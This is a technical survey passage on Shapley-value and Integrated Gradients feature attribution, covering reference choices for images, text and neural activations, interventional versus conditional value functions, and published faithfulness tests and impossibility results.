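Most of the examples so far come from tables, where we can replace one applicant's income with another's. An image classifier takes a number for every pixel, and none of the possible values marks a pixel as missing. Removed pixels are usually set to black, but black is also a colour that real images contain. A program can delete a word from a sentence, but this may reverse the sentence's meaning.

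Zero can be a poor substitute for a removed input even in tabular data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a health model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the reference value for blood sugar is 0, a patient whose reading is also 0 gets an attribution of 0 for blood sugar, although such a reading would be fatal.

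Much of the research on references for images uses Integrated Gradients, a close relative of Baseline Shapley.

### One straight path instead of many orders

Baseline Shapley moves each feature from its reference value to its actual value in a single jump, and averages over all orders of jumping. Integrated Gradients moves all the features together, along a straight line from the reference point b to the input x. At each point on the line it takes the slope of the model's output in each feature, which is how fast the output changes when only that feature changes:

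attribution of feature i = (x_i − b_i) × average slope of f in feature i along the line from b to x

As with Baseline Shapley, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b). The slope at x alone can miss important pixels. In the image network that Sturmfels and colleagues studied, the output for the correct class rose steeply near the reference and then flattened, so even important pixels can have slopes near 0 at x. They took the slopes at 500 points on the line from b to x. If the computed attributions don't add up to nearly f(x) − f(b), the calculation needs more points.

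The smaller of two numbers, f = min(x₁, x₂), shows how the two methods differ. Let the reference be (0,0) and the input (5,1). Everywhere on the line, x₁ is five times x₂, so the minimum is x₂ and a small change in x₁ has no effect. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. For Baseline Shapley, v(none), v(1) and v(2) are all 0, because a feature that is still at 0 keeps the minimum at 0, and v(1,2) is 1. Each feature gets

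½ × ( [0 − 0] + [1 − 0] ) = 0.5

Sundararajan and Najmi use the same example, but the February 2020 version of their paper gives Baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, which don't follow from the paper's definition. They would result if a missing feature were left out of the minimum instead of set to 0, which would make v(1) equal to 5. A theorem in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) also rules out the −1.5, because it shows that Baseline Shapley gives no negative attributions if the output never falls on the way from the reference to the input.

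Both correct answers are reasonable. The credit could be split between the features because the minimum stays at 0 until both rise above 0, or it could all go to x₂ because x₂ limits the result at (5,1).

The Shapley answer moves towards the Integrated Gradients answer if we cut each feature's jump into smaller steps and treat every step as a separate player. x₁ gets ½ with one step per feature, ⅓ with two and ⅙ with five, and its share shrinks towards 0 as the steps get finer. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that, for smooth models in general, the Shapley calculation approaches Integrated Gradients because a random walk through a very fine grid stays close to the straight line.

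Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem. The theorem keeps most of Baseline Shapley's conditions but replaces demand monotonicity with proportionality, which requires the attributions to be in proportion to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is all zeros. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ and the input (5,1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Integrated Gradients needs slopes, so it doesn't work for decision trees.

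With a black reference, Integrated Gradients runs the network on dimmed copies of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley runs it on copies with scattered black pixels, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic. The network may still have to extrapolate on the dimmed copies, because the line from a zero reference can start well outside the region of real data, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

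#### The cost on real images

The main obstacle to using Baseline Shapley on images is the number of possible pixel orders. Even a 28 by 28 pixel image has about 3.2 × 10^1930. For full-size colour photographs, Schut and colleagues measured about 12 minutes per order on a ResNet50, a common image network, and about 100 minutes on a larger network.

Their own method is a compromise between Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley. It randomly divides the pixels into groups and moves one group at a time along a straight line. With a single group, the method is Integrated Gradients, and with one group per pixel, it is Baseline Shapley. With eight groups, one order took about a quarter of a second on the ResNet50. On small pictures of clothing, averages over 10,000 orders came very close to a direct estimate of Baseline Shapley.

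### Black references and black pixels

Like the blood sugar of 0, a black pixel gets no credit when the reference is also black, even if it is part of the object. Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts did not show up as important. If the reference is another colour, pixels of that colour get no credit instead.

They tried four replacements. One was the image that differs as much as possible from the input. It changes every pixel, so every pixel can receive credit, but it contains too much information about the input to represent missing information well. A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to what people think of as missing detail, but it gives more credit to edges and fine texture, because blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. The other two were random colours and the photograph with random noise added.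 In any one draw, a few pixels will happen to match the input and get too little credit, but averaging over many draws removes this problem.

The draws can also be training images. Averaging Integrated Gradients over them is called expected gradients, and it corresponds to the interventional average over background data.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used DeepSHAP to explain a network's prediction, once with an all-black reference and once with 1,000 random training images. The photograph was full of dark pixels, which got little of the credit with the black reference but a large share with the training images. Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues judged by eye that the dark pixels mattered, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the black reference is biased than that the training images give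 accurate results.

#### The 2020 comparison

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the references on 1,000 correctly classified photographs but did not name a best one. In the first test, they swapped the pixels with the highest attributions for either an average value or blurred pixels, and recorded how fast the network's output for the correct class fell. Training images and random colours did better than most of the other references, and the blurred reference did equally well when the test also used blurred pixels. In the second test, they covered a box around the centre of the highlighted area. All the references did about the same, only slightly better than random maps.

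They also warn against choosing the reference whose map looks best. They altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top-left corner indicated the correct answer, then trained a network on it. A simple edge detector produced maps that outlined the digits, as a person would expect, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the corner from the test images made the network's predictions worse, which showed that the network relied on it.

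#### Later tests

Black images remain a popular baseline. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) use one for every path method they compare in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, and describe this as standard practice. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) defines Shapley values for images using one fixed replacement for all hidden pixels.

Schut and colleagues examined how much the choice of reference matters, using a photograph of a toucan that contains a black region and an almost white one. The network gave each of their five references a probability below 0.5 percent of being a toucan. The attributions still looked different for every reference, so a low output doesn't make a reference neutral.

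They then used the same five images in a test on about 1,000 photographs. The score is the network's average output for the original class as pixels are replaced in order of their attributions, so lower is better. The table shows the results of their eight-group method for four of the references.

| Reference in the explanation | Test with black | Test with white | Test with average colour | Test with blur |
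|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.011 | 0.183 | 0.128 | 0.160 |
| White | 0.172 | 0.011 | 0.097 | 0.120 |
| Average colour | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| Blurred copy | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.016 |

Each reference scores best on the test that uses the same replacement. The black reference is the best in the first column and the worst in the other three, so whether a researcher finds that black is the right reference depends on whether they test with black or white pixels. Random noise, the fifth reference, scores best on its own test and second best on three of the other four, so it may be the safest of these choices for someone who doesn't know which replacement matters.

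The best reference can also depend on the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three references on 500 photographs, using ordinary Integrated Gradients and two variants that take different paths from the reference to the image. The scores are DiffID values, and higher is better.

| Method | Zero image | Mean image | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
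| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided variant | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral variant | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method did best with a different reference. Ordinary Integrated Gradients was the most sensitive to the choice of reference, scoring almost twice as high with the blurred copy as with the zero image. Scores for the spectral variant, which the paper proposes, hardly changed.

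*IG2* (2024) scored attribution methods against a ground truth. Integrated Gradients scored 0.536 with a black reference and 0.666 with sampled references, while Kernel SHAP scored 0.747 with a black reference. On this measure, the choice of method mattered at least as much as the choice of reference. In a test that deleted pixels instead, Integrated Gradients with sampled references did better than either method with a black reference.

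For some systems, the choice of replacement values makes little difference. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) tested its own method with hidden regions filled with either zeros or blurred pixels, and got nearly identical results.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a reference that resembles real data and lies on the decision boundary, where the classifier rates two classes as equally likely. In its artificial images, such a reference gave the important pixels positive attributions, as expected, while a random reference gave them a mixture of positive and negative ones. A boundary reference suits the question "why this class and not the other?", but it requires finding a realistic image on the boundary for each comparison.

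A report should describe the reference image in words, because "zero" is ambiguous. Many image programs shift the colours so that the average over the training data is 0. An all-zero input is then the average colour, which is a uniform grey for the ImageNet photographs, and black has negative values. These two references give very different scores in the table from Schut and colleagues.

### Filling the hole with a plausible picture

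A generative model can fill hidden pixels with content that fits the rest of the photograph, which is called inpainting. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) describe replacements that range from an average colour to inpainting. They note that both Shapley values and the tests of them depend on the choice of replacement.

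Averaging the network's outputs over many such fills estimates the conditional value function. A black fill gives single-reference values, and pixels from random training images give interventional ones. The arguments about the three value functions for the loan applicant therefore also apply to photographs. Suppose we hide the patch of fur on a dog's back. A good inpainting model fills the patch with fur again, the classifier still predicts "dog", and the patch gets almost no credit when the rest of the dog is visible. With a black fill, the same patch may get a lot of credit, partly because a dog with a black patch is unlike anything in the training data.

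Schut and colleagues mention diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as a way to approximate the conditional distribution. They warn that a pixel the network never uses could then get credit, as it can with other conditional Shapley values.

Generated fills can also bring in new evidence. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests explanations by using a diffusion model to repaint the patches with the highest attributions as the class that the classifier ranked second. It repaints between 10 and 50 percent of the image. Above 50 percent, the generator often reached the second class just by adding another object. This is a serious limitation for a Shapley calculation, because many of the sets in the formula leave out more than half of the image.

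### Deleting, masking or resampling words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Unlike a table or a grid of pixels, a sequence of tokens can get shorter, so a token can simply be deleted. It can also be replaced with a special mask token or resampled, which means drawing another word in its place.

A toy classifier scores praise as 1, criticism as −1 and anything else as 0, and the score to explain is the one for the phrase "not good". With deletion, "good" alone scores 1, while "not" alone and the empty text score 0. With resampling, the program could keep "not" half of the time and replace it with "very" the other half, and do the same with "good" and "bad". The classifier scores "not bad" and "very good" as 1 and "very bad" as −1.

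| Removal | v(none) | v("not") | v("good") | v(both) | Attribution of "not" | Attribution of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Resampling | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Deletion attributes the entire bad score to "not", because the phrase would be praise without it. Resampling compares "not good" with the average over the four phrases that could fill the same two places. Two of them are praise and two, including "not good", are criticism. Knowing only one of the words doesn't help predict whether the phrase is praise or criticism, so each word is assigned half of the difference between the phrase's score and the average.

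A mask could produce either result. If the classifier ignores the mask, it scores a mask followed by "good" as praise, as with deletion. If it has been trained to predict what the mask might hide, the score may be close to 0. A model that never saw masks in training may give some other score.

Deleting a word moves the later words forward and may leave the text ungrammatical. Resampling avoids this only if the new words fit their context. Drawing them from other texts regardless of context gives interventional values, but the resulting text is often nonsensical. Using a language model to generate words that fit gives an estimate of conditional values, but the model will often restore the removed word. In "the mayor of New York", a model given everything except the last word will probably produce "York" again, so "York" will add little to the prediction when the other words are known.

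A feature can also be a whole part of a prompt, such as an instruction or an attached document. Deleting a document is more natural than deleting a word, since people often write prompts without attached documents. The value function must still return a single number, such as the probability of the answer the model gave to the full prompt. That answer has to stay the same whichever parts of the prompt are removed. *Seeing Through Distractions* applies the same rule to images, where v always refers to the class being explained, whatever label the model gives the masked image.

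Software can mix these definitions without making this obvious. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) replaces missing numbers in tables with their average and missing categories with the most common one. Both replacements are single-reference values. For a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, it instead removes features from the tokenized input. Deletion doesn't exactly match any of the three value functions, because it puts no value in place of the missing feature.

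In vision transformers, deleting part of an image and masking it can lead to different explanations. These networks process an image as a set of square patches, each a token, so a program can drop a patch instead of painting it black. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) measured how much removal itself distorted the results. On all three of its measures, vision transformers had much less of this bias than a ResNet, and dropping patches instead of blacking them out reduced it further. Retraining the ResNet on images with missing parts also made its explanations look more sensible, with more weight on the foreground. The experiments used LIME, which, like Shapley values, explains a prediction by removing parts of the input. The effect could be larger or smaller for text, where removing a word can change the grammar of a sentence.

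### Replacing activations inside the network

To study what a neural network does internally, researchers can treat its components as the features. A component might be a single neuron or a larger unit, and its value is its activation, the number or numbers it passes on. To remove a component, researchers can set its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input.

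Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 6 on the input we want to explain, and that the rest of the network computes max(0, activation − 4), which is 2. On other inputs, the activation is 3 half of the time and 7 the other half. The neuron's credit is 2 minus the output after the replacement:

- with zero, the output is 0 and the credit is 2
- with the average activation of 5, the output is 1 and the credit is 1
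- with activations from other inputs, the output is 0 or 3, which averages 1.5, and the credit is 0.5

The first two figures are single-reference comparisons and the third is interventional. This neuron's activation never falls below 3, so the first figure, which uses zero as the reference, depends on how the network responds to a state it never enters. Zero would be an ordinary value for a neuron that is inactive on most inputs.

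*Visual-TCAV* (2024) compared such replacements in several image networks. It uses Integrated Gradients on the feature maps, the grids of activations that a layer produces, to measure how much a visual concept contributes to a classification. An average feature map gave results close to those with zeros. Random noise changed the results more in the deepest layers, but images with a high attribution for a concept mostly kept their place in the ranking. This is reassuring for comparing images, but the experiment didn't rank components, so it doesn't show that a ranking of neurons would be equally stable.

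DeepSHAP runs the network on a reference image and uses the resulting activations as references for the internal neurons, so nobody has to choose a separate value for each one. It then passes credit back layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi criticized the 2017 version because this makes the result depend on how the network arranges its calculation. For x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with an input of all ones and a reference of all zeros, Baseline Shapley gives each feature ⅓. DeepSHAP gives ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies the first two features first, and ½, ¼ and ¼ if it starts with the last two.

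## Which choice has given more faithful explanations in tests?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what it claims to report, so a test of faithfulness needs a claim to check. Attributions can support at least three. Suppose again that a lender's score is the applicant's income and that schooling has a correlation of 0.8 with income. An attribution for schooling could describe:

- how the model responds to changed inputs (entering a different number for schooling leaves the score as it was, so schooling should get 0)
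- what a feature tells an observer about the output (someone who knows only the applicant's schooling can predict the score fairly well, so schooling should get some credit)
- what produced the data (more schooling may raise people's incomes, or family background may raise both, and the lender's formula contains no information about this)

Sarpong and Commey consider interventional values natural for debugging a model and conditional values natural for measuring predictive importance in the data as observed. Researchers often use either kind to learn what produced the data, although neither formula represents that process. Most published tests evaluate explanations for only one of these three purposes, and the method designed for that purpose usually performs best.

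### Loans and genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues ran two tests with opposite results. In one, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans to predict default. This model is linear in the log odds of default, which it computes as a weighted sum of the features. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, one at a time from the top. The predicted log odds fell far more with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

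In a linear model, setting feature i to its mean lowers the output by β_i (x_i − μ_i), which is exactly the feature's interventional attribution. The interventional ranking therefore sorts the features by the change that the test measures, and no other ranking can produce a larger total fall after any number of steps. Chen and colleagues point out that the result follows from the formula.

A small example shows how the conditional ranking can do worse. Suppose a model's log odds of default equal an applicant's debts. The model doesn't use her number of credit cards, which has a correlation of 0.8 with debts. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the mean. For an applicant with debts of 0.5 and cards of 2, the interventional attributions are 0.5 for debts and 0 for cards, while the conditional ones are −0.3 and 0.8. If she follows the conditional ranking and gets rid of her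 cards first, the model's prediction doesn't change.

The test shows that the features in real loan data are correlated strongly enough for the choice to matter to an applicant who wants advice. It is less useful for deciding what she should do, because one of the features was age, which she cannot change to the mean. The test also holds the other features fixed when it changes one, but a real change in one feature may change others.

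The other test used gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which sets many coefficients to 0, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions, once using interventional Shapley values and once using conditional ones. With both rankings, they found more of the 40 genes than they would have with a random list, and they found more with the conditional ranking than with the interventional one at each position in the list.

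This happens because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Suppose it keeps a bystander with a coefficient of 1 and drops the causal gene, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the two-feature formula gives these average sizes:

| Method | Causal gene (dropped by the model) | Bystander (kept by the model) |
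|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.80 |
| Conditional | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Conditional values give the dropped gene some credit, although it still ranks below the bystander. But they would also have given the bystander 0.36 if the Lasso had kept the causal gene. Sharing credit helped in this data set, but whether it helps in general depends on how often the model drops the right gene and how many bystanders there are.

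The gene test also suited conditional values because the simulated response was an effect of the genes and caused none of them. Conditional attributions can mislead when the outcome affects a feature, as in Martin and Haufe's breakfast example.

Chen and colleagues then kept the interventional values but replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. The Elastic Net recovered more of the 40 genes than the Lasso had with interventional values. They describe it as similarly effective to the Lasso with conditional values, while needing much less computation. Estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while tuning and fitting an Elastic Net took seconds.

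This is good advice for a biologist, who can choose her model, but an auditor can't use it because she has to explain the model the lender already has.

### When the right answer is the interventional value

Janzing and colleagues also tested their position on linear models, where they thought the correct attributions were obvious. If f = α₀ + α₁x₁ + … + α_n x_n, a prediction differs from the average prediction by the sum of the terms α_j (x_j − E[X_j]). They treated each term as the true attribution of its feature and measured how far the interventional and conditional values were from it.

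The simulated data had three normally distributed features with random correlations. One feature had a coefficient of 0, and the others had coefficients drawn at random in each of 1,000 runs. A second simulation did the same with ten features, three with coefficients of 0. A test on real data used 10,299 recordings of people carrying smartphones, with 561 features each. Each of 1,000 runs picked four features at random, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained a random recording. The interventional values, from the shap package, came closer to the chosen ground truth than the conditional values from shapr.

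But α_j (x_j − E[X_j]) is the interventional value itself, so the interventional error in these experiments is only sampling error and would shrink to 0 with enough background data. A perfect conditional estimate would still count as wrong. For the applicant with above-average income and schooling, the true conditional values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the test would record an error of 0.4 on each feature. The interventional method was most precise for features with a coefficient of 0, as expected, because it gives unused features exactly 0.

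The experiments illustrate how much the two definitions can differ on ordinary correlated data. They assume that the interventional value is the right target, so they can't show that it is. Support for that assumption has to come from Janzing and colleagues' causal argument, which is a good argument for the claim about changed inputs.

### Tests that favour conditional values

Frye and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their work on the data manifold. Interventional explanations often failed their outlier test, in which the right answer was the five features they had altered. Having a known answer makes the test better evidence than a comparison with a formula, but it is still evidence about what makes a point unusual in the data. They also computed the conditional values directly from the distributions that had generated the data. Someone with a real dataset would have to estimate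 those distributions, and would probably make more errors than the test recorded.

#### A model trained to ignore sex

A result from another of their experiments can be used to support either side. They trained a neural network on records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in its output when only the value for sex is changed. The new model was as accurate as the old one and made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of people.

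The interventional attribution of sex, averaged over the data, dropped to 0, while the conditional attributions hardly changed. Frye and colleagues regard the 0 as a failure because it makes the new model appear not to depend on sex, even though the model treats men and women nearly as the old one did.

The interventional value of 0 is, however, a correct description of how the model responds to changed inputs. Training penalized the model for changing its prediction when the entry for sex was flipped, and it no longer does so. The conditional values correctly show that knowing a person's sex still helps an observer predict the model's output about as much as before. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender's changes made a difference to women should look at the conditional values or, more simply, at the predictions.

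#### Negative shares of accuracy

Frye and colleagues simulate disease severity, treatment and death, and they blame the simulation's result on unrealistic inputs. Half of the simulated patients are severe cases. Treatment is intensive for 90 percent of the severe cases and 10 percent of the others. The risk of death is as follows.

| | Mild treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Not severe | 20% | 10% |
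| Severe | 90% | 80% |

To measure a feature's share of the model's accuracy, they explain the probability the model gives to each patient's actual outcome, then average the attributions over all patients. From these risks, the interventional shares are 0.217 for severity and −0.023 for treatment, and the conditional shares are 0.140 and 0.054. Both pairs add up to 0.194.

The share is negative because the model rightly lowers the predicted risk for patients with intensive treatment, while those patients die more often than others because they are sicker. Taken alone, the adjustment for treatment moves the prediction away from the usual outcome. The interventional value correctly reflects this, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the information about treatment provides, which someone choosing features would want to know. Frye and colleagues instead trace the negative share to the weight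 that the interventional method puts on rare combinations. But all four combinations occur (the rarest each make up 5 percent of patients), and the model is correct on all of them.

The negative share was larger on real data about abalone. The task was to predict whether an abalone was older or younger than the median, and seven of the eight features were tightly correlated lengths and weights. Unrealistic combinations probably do matter there, because few real abalone have one animal's length and another's weight.

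#### Handwritten digits

Frye and colleagues compared pixel attribution maps for a network that recognized handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy. The conditional maps clearly showed the pen strokes, while the interventional ones spread weaker attributions over the whole area. However, Sturmfels and colleagues showed with their altered digits that a clear map can be wrong about what the network uses.

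A more informative result was that the interventional attributions came mainly from sets of known pixels that already covered most of the image, while the conditional attributions came from much smaller sets. With fewer known pixels, the interventional method gave the network a mixture of two digits, and the output was of little use. This supports the complaint that mixed inputs give unhelpful outputs, without relying on visual judgment of the attributions.

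### Scores that only one definition can win

Frye and colleagues also introduced the score that Olsen and Christensen later used to rank estimators. It is the average squared gap between the model's output and the estimated v(S), so lower is better. Here are their results.

| Method | Drug use | Abalone | Census | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.0634 | 0.0647 | 0.0344 | 0.0448 |
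| Conditional, autoencoder | 0.0536 | 0.0293 | 0.0300 | 0.0257 |
| Conditional, surrogate regression | 0.0441 | 0.0200 | 0.0250 | 0.0121 |

The drug data had only ten yes-or-no features, so the conditional averages could also be calculated directly from matching cases. This gave a score of 0.0436, the best possible, and surrogate regression came within 0.0005 of it.

It is tempting to read the top row as a sign that interventional explanations are less accurate. For any set of known values, however, the expected squared gap splits into two parts:

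expected squared gap = variance of f(X) given x_S + (conditional v(S) − estimated v(S))²

The score is the sum of a variance that is the same for every method and the squared distance from the conditional value function, so conditional values get the lowest, and best, score by definition. Even an exact interventional estimate would score badly whenever the two definitions give different values.

For people whose schooling is one standard deviation above the mean, when the lender's score is their income, the conditional v(schooling) is 0.8 and the interventional one is 0. The expected squared gap between v(schooling) and the lender's score is 0.36 for the conditional value and 1.00 for the interventional value. If we instead draw each income from the whole population, as the interventional method does, the gap is 1.00 for the interventional value and 1.64 for the conditional value. The interventional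 method would win on this second measure for every data set, but that would be as uninformative as the conditional method's win on the first.

Frye and colleagues' score is still useful for choosing between estimators of conditional values. Olsen and colleagues compared such estimators in 884 simulation settings, but adding more settings would not show whether a lender should use conditional values at all.

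The same problem affects deletion tests, which replace the top-ranked features and record how fast the output changes. Schut and colleagues compared reference images and showed that an explanation has an advantage if the test replaces features the same way the explanation did.

### Can an irrelevant feature get the most credit?

Some critics think Shapley values have a deeper problem than which value function to use. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logic-based definition of relevance. They look for minimal sets of features that guarantee the prediction. If the features in such a set keep their values, the output stays the same whatever the other features are, and removing any feature from the set would lose this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these minimal sets, and irrelevant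 otherwise.

One of their examples has four features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. The first three features guarantee that output because all three are 1, not exactly two. No other minimal set of features guarantees it, so x₄ is irrelevant. Yet x₄ has a Shapley value of 0.17, the largest in absolute value, while the other three features get −0.12 each.

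The value function in these examples averages over all combinations of the unknown features with equal weight, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in 2010. This makes the features independent, so the interventional and conditional values are identical and the critique applies to both. The problem also occurs with a single reference point. With a reference of all zeros, x₄ gets 0.25 and the others get −0.083 each.

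The attribution to x₄ is 0.17 because the model can output 1 only if x₄ is 1. Learning that x₄ is 1 therefore raises the expected output, from 3/16 to 3/8 if nothing else is known. The other features then bring it down to 0. The attributions correctly describe average effects on the expected output, but they mislead anyone who reads them as a list of reasons for the output of 0, in order of importance.

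Attributions of 0 can mislead too. Suppose the model returns x₁ if x₃ is 0 and x₂ if x₃ is 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The third feature belongs to a minimal set, because x₂ and x₃ together guarantee the output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0. Learning x₃ raises the expected output by 0.25 if only x₂ is known and lowers it by 0.25 if only x₁ is known. These effects cancel, much as opposite comparisons did for the hour of the day in Merrick and Taly's bike model.

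*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are models in which an irrelevant feature has the largest attribution. It also gives lower bounds on how many models can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero value. For four features, the bound is about 250 of the 65,536 possible models. Huang and Marques-Silva call these bounds loose, so the real number may be much higher, but the proofs don't show how often trained models behave this way.

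#### What the critics' definition requires

Shapley values were never guaranteed to meet Marques-Silva and Huang's standard. The axioms give 0 to a feature that adds nothing to any set, but x₄ adds something to several sets. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that people widely believe Shapley values measure a feature's real influence, and they quote earlier papers that describe them this way. This is a fair criticism of how people interpret Shapley values, but it less clearly shows that the values themselves are wrong.

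Their standard also depends on a choice much like the one between value functions. A set counts as a guarantee only if the output stays the same for every combination of the other features, including combinations that could not occur. Suppose two columns always hold the same income and the model uses only one of them. Knowing the other column fixes the output for every real applicant, but it doesn't count as a guarantee, so the definition agrees with the interventional method in this case.

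Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative measure, based on listing all the minimal sets, that gives 0 to exactly the irrelevant features. They acknowledge that it is hard to compute for complex models. The critique has had a mixed reception among other researchers. NeurIPS rejected the *Refutation* in 2023, as noted in the paper itself, while *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of the shorter *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023).

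### What an attribution cannot reveal about small changes

Many people want to know what would happen to a prediction if one feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attributions can't answer this better than random guessing. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- complete: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data
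- linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution is what it would get if its own function were the whole model

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose two lenders score applicants by income alone, and the reference point is an income of 0, where both scores are 0. The first lender gives 5 points per unit of income. The second gives 10 points per unit up to 1.5 and subtracts 10 points per unit above that. An applicant with an income of 2 scores 10 with both lenders, so income gets an attribution of 10 in both cases. If her income rises to 2.1, her score rises to 10.5 with the first lender and falls to 9 with the second.

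Income can also get different attributions for two lenders that respond to her raise in the same way. A third lender could, like the first, give 5 points per unit around her income but score an income of 0 at −20. Income would then get 30 instead of 10. The attribution changes because it depends on how the model behaves at the reference point, even though the question is about its behavior near her income.

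Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a statistical test. A user sees only the attributions and has to decide, for example, whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The researchers judge each decision rule by its worst case over all the models in a class. No rule is guaranteed to beat guessing when two conditions hold. The class must be rich enough to include models that bend the way the second lender's formula does, as ordinary neural networks can. The background data must also include some cases outside the neighbourhood the user asks about.

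Linear models are an exception because their slope is the same everywhere. Both tests that favoured interventional values, Chen and colleagues' loan test and Janzing and colleagues' simulations, used linear models. They therefore provide little evidence about whether an interventional ranking would help an applicant when the lender uses a neural network.

#### Do conditional values escape?

All three kinds of values are complete. Interventional and single-reference values are also linear, but conditional values don't meet the definition of linear when features are correlated. The lender's score is a sum of functions, one for each feature, and schooling's function is 0. A linear method would therefore give schooling 0, but the conditional method gives it 0.4. The theorem therefore doesn't cover conditional values in general.

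That gives no reason to prefer conditional Shapley values for questions about small changes. The theorem still applies to them when the features are independent, and when the features are correlated, they also credit features that have no effect on the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the methods can also fail on average over a set of polynomial models, and they report failures in experiments on eight standard data sets of tables and images. These results address the objection that a guarantee for the worst case is a lot to ask, and that few trained models turn downwards just before an applicant's income. They also mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near 0 that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result. By the theorem, a value near 0 doesn't justify that conclusion.

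They propose stating the question and testing it directly on the model. If an applicant asks whether a higher income would help, the lender can enter several higher incomes and look at the scores. This takes more runs of the model for each question, but each run provides part of the answer. Even in Chen and colleagues' loan test, one could have obtained the interventional ranking without computing Shapley values, by setting each feature to its mean and sorting the results.

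### Tests since 2025

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 compare interventional with conditional values against a known answer. Lee and colleagues do so with an age rule and Martin and Haufe with simulated patients, and each paper introduces a new method that fits the chosen answer. Other recent work uses known answers for different purposes. *CAS* (2026), for example, simulates an outcome with three treatments that a patient may or may not receive. This gives only eight combinations, so *CAS* can calculate the true causal Shapley values exactly and compare them with those from a fitted random forest. The comparison measures how well an estimate recovers what produced the data, but not whether interventional or conditional values would come closer.

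Another approach is to change a feature and see whether the attributions predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 features that a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks internal activations into separate features) identified inside a language model. For a linear classifier built on these features, the size of the SHAP values had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but their sign had almost no correlation with the direction (−0.05). The classifier's own weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. With a small neural network as the classifier, the correlation for size was 0.28, and no method reliably predicted direction. These results are discouraging for people who hope to steer models with SHAP, because it ought to do well on a test that measures responses to changed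 inputs. They don't favour any value function over another.

Two works compare interventional and conditional attributions by using them in a detector. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses the attributions to detect when a model's data have changed, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses them to guess which group a person belongs to. Both measure how well the detector performs on four tasks with US census data. The detector's accuracy is a sensible measure for someone who only wants the detector, but it is a poor guide to faithfulness, because a detector can succeed with attributions that misreport the model as long as they differ between the groups.

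#### Do people decide better?

User studies that compare value functions are rarer still. An early user study of SHAP in general, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), had people judge whether a model's alerts were correct, with and without explanations. It concluded that SHAP explanations alone were possibly not that useful for the task.

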